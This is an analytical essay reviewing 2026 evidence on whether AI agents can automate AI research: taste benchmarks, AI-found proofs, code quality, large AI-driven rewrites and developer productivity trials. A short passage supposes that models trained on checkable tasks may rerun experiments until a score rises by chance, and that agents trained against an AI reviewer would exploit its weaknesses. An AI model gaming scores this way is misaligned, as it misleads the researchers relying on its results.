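Feedback probably explains much of the difference. A model that chooses a poor experiment in TasteVal sees the result and can choose a better one next time, much as a coding agent learns from a failed test. In TASTE, it has to judge a whole project from a description. Jaffe and Sherburn find that efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The best expert attempts had a 2.3-fold lead, or 1.2 doublings, so at that rate models would have caught up around June 2026. A forecast that still puts AI well behind people at choosing the next experiment, which is one part of taste, is therefore probably out of date.

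TASTE needs more careful interpretation because its answer key is human opinion. To build it, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments made with strong confidence after discussion. The benchmark's 92 pairs are those where a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

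People agree about clear cases but hardly at all about close ones. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may have been right. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers could discuss their answers while the models could not. The reply was that varying how long a model reasons is a more principled way to give it a second chance. Longer reasoning helped Fable 5, which rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, but most models stayed near chance.

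Some of Fable 5's errors may be easy to correct. Each proposal answered a prompt, such as a worry about a particular weakness in a safety test. Researchers and models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models focused on the prompt anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Since it scored 60% overall, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs. The gap in taste may therefore be smaller than the scores of 60% and 77% suggest.

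A rough calculation combines the two skills. Suppose only one proposal in a group is worth pursuing, and a researcher or a model picks one by comparing proposals in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Researchers make each comparison correctly 77% of the time and the model 60%. Once the project starts, researchers need 2.3 times as much compute as the model.

| Proposals in the group | Researchers pick the good one | Model picks the good one | Model's successes per unit of compute (researchers = 1) |
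|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 60% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 59% | 36% | 1.4 |
| 8 | 46% | 22% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 35% | 13% | 0.85 |

The model's advantage in running experiments outweighs its weaker choice of projects until there are more than about eight proposals. If people chose the project and the model chose the experiments, the team would score 2.3 in every row. The exact break-even point means little, because the calculation treats researchers' opinions as the truth and combines results from two different models. But a small weakness in judging proposals can become a large one when a company has many possible directions and can pursue only a few.

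*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* measures taste by using citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, to rank 200 papers from early 2024. This avoids the need for a panel of experts, but papers also gather citations because their authors are famous, and a recent model may have learned from its training data which papers did well. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, describes a test that Anthropic ran on real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step was judged better than the researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. If those figures are right, they fit the TasteVal result, since choosing a next step in the middle of a project is much closer to TasteVal's task than to TASTE's.

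### METR's judgment tasks

The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added to METR's tests in November 2026 are closer to TASTE, because people have to decide whether the work is good. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

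These seemingly conflicting statements could both be true, because a design might be barely acceptable and still not be one that METR would want to use. The article doesn't define either standard. Until both are clear, a forecaster shouldn't count any AI-designed evaluation as useful, but should still count moving from clearly below a bar to slightly above it in a year as progress.

Models were worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments in the other task. Those arguments probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) included in its September tests of Opus 5.5. No experiment can settle whether a philosophical argument is good, so the task is about as different from coding as a test for language models can be. It is also fairly different from most AI research, where an experiment usually settles the question eventually.

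METR's evaluations of individual models show a similar division. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. By the autumn, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters may have to rely on a few coarse grades, such as those for evaluation design, for some time.

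### Proofs and algorithms found by AI

The best evidence that AI can have important new ideas comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations and no fewer. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the true answer to be 2. The AI therefore found a better method than anyone had before and disproved a widely held expectation.

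The day before, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the problem of connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. Linear time means that the running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. For decades, researchers had wanted a deterministic algorithm this fast, meaning one that makes no random choices. In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The three checked, simplified and clarified the result.

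It's hard to dismiss results like these as tuning, and anyone who argued in 2024 that language models could only recombine known methods should have changed their mind by now. Finding these results must have involved choosing among many approaches and giving up on those that led nowhere, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly. The results also count against the idea that agents lose their way on anything that takes days. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that an AI research system found its proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run.

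Still, these problems differ from most AI research in ways that matter to a forecast. People had already chosen the questions and agreed that they were important. A proof is either correct or not, and a computer can often check it, so a model can discard its failures without anyone reading them. Failed attempts also use only the model's own computation, whereas testing a new training method requires training a model, and the result is noisy and may not hold for a larger one.

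The amount of compute each attempt takes can greatly affect an agent's chance of success, even if the quality of its ideas stays the same. Suppose one in every 200 of its ideas is good. Epoch's budget of 3,000 GPU-hours would allow 600 attempts at five GPU-hours each, giving the agent a 95% chance of finding at least one good idea. If each attempt took 1,000 GPU-hours, the budget would allow only three, and the chance would be 1.5%. A mathematician's agent can usually make many attempts, but an agent working on the training of large models can often make only a few, unless small experiments predict the results of large ones.

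A famous result may also do little for AI progress. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, but an exponent of 9/4 may not make training much faster. The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become very large, and it ignores overhead that can be huge at the sizes people use. Another 2026 result, Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had built a great deal of theory on the assumption that nobody could do this. For a list of a billion numbers, however, the new exponent would reduce the work by less than 2%, even with no extra overhead.

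The discoveries are therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of how much faster AI research will go. Forecasters should now expect agents to invent things wherever a problem is clearly stated and attempts are easy to check. Some parts of AI research meet both conditions, including the design of algorithms for specific operations and some optimizer theory.

### Does skill at checkable work spread?

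The most important disagreement behind forecasts of automated research is probably about whether training AI models on mathematics and programming also improves their judgment. If it does, models will develop good research judgment a little after they become good at coding, for the same reasons. Otherwise, companies will need another way to train judgment, and coding benchmarks won't show when they have found one.

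There are good reasons to expect some transfer. Training on checkable problems rewards habits, such as considering an alternative or rechecking one's own argument, that are useful in almost any kind of thinking. Fable 5 did better on TASTE when it reasoned for longer, even though research proposals can't be checked automatically. When Kirgis and colleagues turned reasoning off for both of their questions, the papers were so much worse that the team didn't send them to the graders. But longer reasoning took Fable 5 only to 60% on TASTE, and it didn't make either shadow paper acceptable.

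TASTE also allows a first attempt at testing whether, among models of about the same age, the better coder is the better judge. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks, yet both score near chance on TASTE, while Fable 5 scores 60%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so these results can't show whether the skills are separate. Distinguishing a true 60% from a true 50% would take about 200 pairs if the two models' errors were unrelated. A larger version of TASTE would therefore be one of the cheaper ways to learn about transfer from coding to research judgment.

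Evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. If the models' large gains in programming and mathematics transferred strongly and quickly, the models would presumably be better at the rest of the job by now.

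Training on checkable tasks might even make some kinds of judgment worse. A model that has learned to satisfy requests could easily overrate a proposal because it answers the prompt, as models did in TASTE. A model that has learned to raise scores may keep rerunning an experiment until it gets a high score by chance. It is not proven that this kind of training causes either fault, but one would expect it to, and the faults could be harder to notice in a more capable model.

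Companies may not need transfer if they can make judgment checkable. A company could use an AI reviewer to score research and train agents to raise the score, since the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations noticed many of the same faults as the human graders. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but explain why it isn't yet convincing. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. Training agents to raise a reviewer's score would push them much harder to exploit weaknesses like that. TasteVal may offer a better starting point, because wasted compute is easier to measure than paper quality.

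Frontier progress may also depend less on open-ended research than academics tend to assume. Much of it could come from improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that this can speed up narrow work such as making systems more efficient, but doubt it will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. In a more cautious paper with Kirgis, they write that nobody knows how much frontier development relies on open-ended research. That seems right, and it leaves a serious gap in everyone's forecasts, because the companies that could measure this have published very little about how they made their largest advances.

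The answer matters more for forecasting SAR than for forecasting acceleration, because a company can't reach SAR while people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, says people still do both. Forecasters of SAR should therefore closely watch future shadow evaluations, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to run on more papers and with newer models. A higher grade would be good evidence of progress, but it would be even more informative if an agent abandoned a failing approach on the third day and started again with a better one.

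## Does coding success predict success on long-lived systems?

Test results don't measure how well an agent chooses what to study, and they are also a poor guide to whether software will last. Most people who change a long-lived system didn't write the part they are changing, so they need readable code and documentation. They need a consistent design, so that understanding one part helps them guess how the next one works. They also need a record of why earlier engineers made odd-looking choices, or someone will eventually delete a line that was preventing a crash.

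AI research depends on long-lived systems. The code for one experiment may be useless within a week, but it usually runs on shared software that loads the data, splits training across thousands of chips, saves progress and restarts after a fault. Dozens of researchers may rely on that software at once. A change that speeds up one team's runs could alter the order of another team's training data. Because nothing would crash, the second team might get slightly wrong results for months without noticing. If agents make such changes faster than anyone can understand them, a company's research could become less reliable even as it produces more code.

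### What reviewers find in code that passes

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic scoring with human review on 18 issues (bug reports and requests for features) from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. This is the comparison in which none of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet solutions that METR's staff reviewed were ready to merge. They reviewed 15, of which only four had passed the developers' tests, and even these four had plenty wrong with them:

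- All four lacked adequate tests for the new code.
- Three had poor or missing documentation.
- Three broke the project's rules on formatting or data types.
- Two had other quality problems, such as brittle or long-winded code.
- One got the core function wrong, which the tests had missed.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one of the four, about a third of the time it took to resolve the average issue from scratch. An agent can therefore fail this standard and still save some work, although the estimate leaves out the time spent finding the faults. METR suspected that such repairs were part of the reason experienced developers had worked more slowly with AI in its earlier trial.

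Four solutions is a small sample, and METR's staff don't run either project. METR (2026) therefore recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that five AI models had written for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. METR mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each solution.

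The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so some rejections reflect reviewers' taste or standards that have since changed. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after the adjustment, about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests weren't good enough to accept.

Some of the rejections were for style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem at all. METR also converted both standards into 50% time horizons:

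| Model | Horizon if passing the tests counts as success | Horizon if the maintainer must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact minutes are uncertain because the issues vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. But the gap is large for every model after the first, and METR puts it at roughly sevenfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking of the models also changes. GPT-5 came second when judged by the tests but tied for last when judged by the maintainers, who often objected to the quality of its code.

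Newer Claude models improved on what maintainers care about. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, many solutions went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out. The study is therefore good evidence that maintainers accept fewer solutions than pass the tests, but very weak evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly.

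If the gap stays sevenfold, the maintainers' horizon will trail the test-based one by 2.8 doublings, or 10 to 12 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 to 4.3 months. If the maintainers' horizon instead doubles half as fast as the test-based one, the gap will be nearly fiftyfold after two years, even if the test-based horizon doubles only every 4.3 months.

Several features of the study make agents look worse than they would in practice. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

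The best evidence on results with feedback comes from dotnet/runtime, the millions of lines of code at the core of Microsoft's .NET platform. Microsoft let GitHub's Copilot coding agent contribute to it for ten months from May 2025. The agent's 878 pull requests had a success rate of 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for those by Microsoft staff, so the agent's changes failed about two and a half times as often. This is much closer to human performance than the maintainer study would suggest, though people chose which jobs to give the agent and probably kept the hardest for themselves. The success rate also shows only that changes met the project's standards when someone accepted them.

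### Many changes to the same code

SWE-bench gives an agent a fresh copy of code that people wrote, and the test ends before anyone has to build on the agent's solution. In benchmarks of successive changes, the agent writes a small program and then repeatedly extends its own code as it receives new requirements, so an early shortcut can make later changes much harder.

Small differences in code quality compound quickly. Suppose that each change by agent A makes every later change take 1% longer, while each change by agent B adds 0.2%. No single-issue benchmark could detect the difference. After 100 changes, A's code takes 2.7 times as long to change as it did at the start, and B's takes 1.2 times as long. After 200 changes, the figures are 7.3 and 1.5.

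A falling success rate over such a series doesn't prove that the code is getting worse, because the later requirements may simply be harder. To distinguish the two, testers can have the agent also attempt the late changes on a well-designed human version of the same program. If it does much better there, its own earlier code is the likely cause of the decline. Even a good result wouldn't show that the agent can handle every difficulty of real maintenance, because one agent making twenty changes in an afternoon never has to work out why a colleague who left two years ago wrote the code a certain way.

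### Rebuilding a program from its behavior

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests whether agents can complete much larger pieces of software. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and some sample tests, and can run the original as often as it likes. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages. To succeed, the new program must exactly match the original's output on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of these, so an agent can't pass by memorizing the answers to the visible ones.

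Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would have needed between 2 and 17 weeks, or $12,000 to $102,000 of labor at $150 an hour. The best AI versions of gotree still counted as failures because they passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing an edge case in a rarely used command. The benchmark's scores may therefore understate how much useful software the agents produce.

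Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), solving 56% of tasks. The Decoder notes that every model still failed the most complex tasks, although Epoch allowed very long attempts, including one that took 19 days and cost $2,600. Opus 4.7 is no longer among the strongest models, so 56% is probably too low for a forecast made now. However, some of the open-source programs that models had to rebuild were very likely in their training data, which could have inflated the scores. Epoch found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild some they had memorized, so memorization can't explain most of the results.

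MirrorCode is strong evidence that agents can design and finish a program of many thousands of lines without losing track of what they are doing, which is a real advance over fixing single issues. But the agents can answer almost any question about what the new program should do by checking the original, and engineers building something new have no such reference. MirrorCode also doesn't grade the code itself, so an agent could put everything in one enormous, unreadable file and still get full marks.

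### The rewrites of 2026

Software companies have long avoided rewriting large programs. In a famous 2000 essay, the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). But by November 2026, several companies, including Shopify and X, had started or finished a major rewrite. Two of the best documented cases are Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and the runtime behind GitHub's Copilot, which manages an agent's sessions, tools and calls to a model.

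| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig (535,496 lines) | TypeScript |
| Result | About 780,000 lines of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days in May 2026 | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of using the models | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Method | All at once | 128 pull requests, with normal releases continuing |

Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the rewrite would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 did most of the rewrite. The account is therefore not neutral, but it describes the work in unusual detail.

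Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned this into a written guide. They tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes and were told to look for reasons the changes were wrong. Early on, the copies kept undoing one another's work, until Sumner banned the commands responsible. When Claude made mistakes, Sumner usually changed its instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

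Bun's tests made this possible. They contain more than a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without translation. The agents always had a program to copy and a way to find where their copy differed. The essay *What's in a codebase?* argues that existing code is the most faithful specification of a product, because users and engineers deal with it every day. That used to be a reason not to rewrite, since people starting again would forget much of what the old code did, but agents can translate all of it line by line.

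The tests missed some regressions, meaning things that worked before the rewrite and then broke. Sumner lists 19 known ones and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list sat inside a safety check. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust drops it from the version that users receive, so a feature broke only in that version.

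In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, makes a sharper objection, asking how tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code could validate a million new lines that nobody had reviewed. This is a good argument against calling the new code bug-free, but a port only has to behave like the old program, including its faults. Passing a million checks is decent evidence that it does, especially since Sumner also read a lot of the code alongside the original.

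Bun's design also came from people. Sumner deliberately kept the old structure and says that anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. Bun therefore shows that agents can translate code very quickly while preserving a human design, but it is much weaker evidence that they can produce a design a team could work with for ten years.

GitHub took a slower route, replacing its Copilot runtime piece by piece. Toub (2026), who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) explains that the old and new parts could run together, so the team could test and review each piece while still shipping releases. The new runtime was at least three times as fast in GitHub's benchmarks.

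Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that teammates reviewed this work and built the connections to other software, though people often describe it as the work of one engineer. Despite their review, no human read all 800,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, which is a guess, reading them once would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a working year. In an ordinary project, whoever wrote each part usually understood it, at least on the day they wrote it. A company whose training software had grown this way might find that nobody on staff could explain why some part of it works as it does.

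### Upkeep so far

The early record for Bun is mixed. In July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files inside a copy of Claude Code, which suggests that the new Bun was already running on very many computers. Sumner reports that Claude Code switched to it in June and that hardly anyone noticed. This is good evidence that the port works.

Lockwood (2026) looked at the project's public records in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* and was less impressed. By July 27, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a regular release, its longest gap since at least 2022, and outside users could get the Rust version only as a preview. The number of open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days.

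Those numbers have more than one explanation. A team that has just replaced its whole program might delay a release, and a bot that looks for bugs all day will propose a lot of fixes. But somebody has to decide what to do with each fix, and if the backlog keeps growing, the agents are producing changes faster than the project can handle them, much as Anthropic's employees can't keep up with reading their agents' output. It would help to know how many of those pull requests the team merged, how many it threw away, and how often a merged fix caused a new bug.

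Recent agents haven't existed long enough for anyone to observe them maintaining a system for years. The Rust version of Bun, for example, was less than seven months old at the start of December 2026. Waiting would only partly solve the problem. At the recent pace, the time horizon doubles about six times in two years, so by the end of a two-year study, the newest models would have horizons roughly 64 times as long as those of the models studied. The newer models would also have been maintaining the older models' code, making it hard to tell whether a system lasted because it was written well or because better agents kept repairing it.

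Today's quality problems might matter less if code becomes easier to repair. METR also raises the possibility that AI needs less documentation and tidiness than people do, because it works faster and has better short-term memory, but considers this somewhat unlikely for large and complex projects. That doubt is reasonable because an agent that opens an unfamiliar system without notes from earlier sessions is much like a new employee, and probably has as much need to know why a strange line of code is there.

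For now, a forecaster could expect agents to do well at porting training software that has thorough tests, and could allow a delay of about a year for changes that human maintainers must approve. Forecasts for systems that agents design and maintain alone need a much wider range, which a fairly cheap experiment could narrow. MirrorCode already has human and AI versions of the same programs. Researchers could ask engineers and agents who have seen neither version to make the same ten changes to both, then compare how long the changes take and how much they break.

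## Using developer productivity studies

Most of the tests so far measured what an agent can do alone. Inside AI companies, people still direct and check the agents, so a forecaster also needs to know how much more those people get done with agents. A benchmark score can't show this, because an agent that solves half its tasks could save an engineer a lot of time, or it could slow the engineer down if they have to read every failed attempt before doing the job by hand.

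A randomized trial measures AI's effect on productivity more directly. Researchers randomly choose which tasks or people get AI, then compare the results. Because nobody picks out the tasks that suit AI, the tasks done with and without it should be about equally hard on average. But the result also depends on the people in the trial and their projects, so it can be hard to apply elsewhere.

### METR's 2025 trial

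*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The projects were mature and typically had more than a million lines of code. The tasks were real bug reports and feature requests that the developers listed themselves, and they took about two hours on average. Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

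Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Becker and colleagues defined each task before randomly assigning whether developers could use AI on it, and this mattered a lot. For work of the same forecast length, developers wrote 47% more lines of code when they could use AI. That work also took 19% longer, so they wrote about 24% more lines per hour. A study that measured productivity by lines of code would have reported a sizable gain from the same work.

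The team examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best. The projects were big and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. It also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The trial was too small to measure how much each explanation mattered.

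Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier, though the evidence on this was mixed.

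The 19% slowdown comes from developers using early-2025 tools, who had unusually little to gain from them. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. Time horizons have since grown from about an hour to roughly a work week, so citing the 19% as a fact about AI in late 2026 is a serious mistake. The gap between how much developers thought AI sped them up and its measured effect may hold up better, since it concerns people's judgment of their own work.

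### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The experiment included 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and 143 code repositories, some of which were newer and less mature than those in the first trial.

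| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR (2026) writes the second result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. The minus sign refers to the change in time, so these developers were faster with AI. Both new intervals include zero change.

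METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

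This kind of selection can hide most of an effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and that AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The saving across all ten is 27%, but the measured saving is only 5% if the developer keeps those four out of the trial.

Another problem was that one developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to manual work. Developers who ran an agent also often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration".

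That conclusion is probably right, but the argument from missing tasks depends on developers' ability to predict where AI will help. They withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and in the first trial their expectations were badly wrong. If they were wrong again, AI might help about as much with the missing tasks as with the others.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found a 6% speedup overall, with 12% on tasks where developers had predicted saving at least an hour and 5% on the rest. Developers' predictions therefore seem to have been somewhat informative by late 2025, but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no margins of error.

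The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. TFD then made the deliberately generous assumption that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and resembled the best cases in the sample. This raised the overall speedup to about 20%, far below the doubling that many developers report. But no such adjustment can account for a task that goes from 20 hours to two if the data include nothing like it.

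### Later studies of output

Because few people will now agree to work without AI on some of their tasks, newer studies mostly compare people or companies and count what they produce. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026. Those who adopted Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, on top of any gain from the AI tools already in their code editors. But the agents weren't randomly assigned, and the busiest engineers were more likely to try them, so the result depends on how well the researchers estimated what adopters would have merged without them.

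Pull requests may also be the wrong thing to count. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 companies and found that adopting agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished work items and projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The items didn't take longer to complete either, judging by a model's predictions. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back. These are averages over whole companies, including engineers who rarely used agents, so heavy users could have gained more than 12%.

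The new trial most relevant to forecasters is about research. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists access to Claude Code for two months and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The scientists given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

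Six months is a short time to produce a paper, so the extra projects may still turn into publications. The trial compares researchers who were offered free access to AI with researchers who weren't, but the control group also used AI. For example, 42% of the researchers with free access used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the others. The effect of going from no AI to heavy use could therefore be considerably larger than 14%.

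Researchers whom Anthropic followed after they had taken up coding agents on their own also produced more research than those who hadn't. The trial found no such rise in papers. Part of the difference may therefore come from the kind of person who adopts agents early, which is a reason to give less weight to similar comparisons among programmers.

Working faster can also have drawbacks that appear later. In a randomized trial with 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that AI help lowered their scores on a comprehension test, except when they used it for explanations. A study that stops measuring when the task is done would miss this effect.

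Reviews of this literature reach no clear answer, which is unsurprising given how many measures the studies use. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a single study typically uses five.

### Asking people, and reading their transcripts

Surveys are cheap and quick, and AI companies can run them on the people whose work matters to the forecast. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more value they produced with it. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question's wording.

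The 2025 trial gives a crude way to discount such answers. Developers in it thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually 0.84 times as fast. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If people in 2026 overestimate by the same factor, those who report being three times as fast are really about twice as fast. However, there is no strong reason to expect the factor to stay the same, and METR says it is hard to tell how much surveys overstate the gains.

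METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

Staff surveys at AI companies have had more basic faults. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Its February 2026 Risk Report used a survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its review of that report, METR objected to the small sample, the question framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the survey gave it little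 support. The worry in that case was that a survey might understate what AI can do, so we can't assume that staff surveys always overstate it.

METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, use larger samples, and survey managers or people who study productivity at the company. Managers may be less impressed than developers by how quickly code is written.

Researchers can also estimate time savings from records of what people did with agents. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It used a model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. METR then divided this estimate by the time people had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another. The person with the highest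 ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time.

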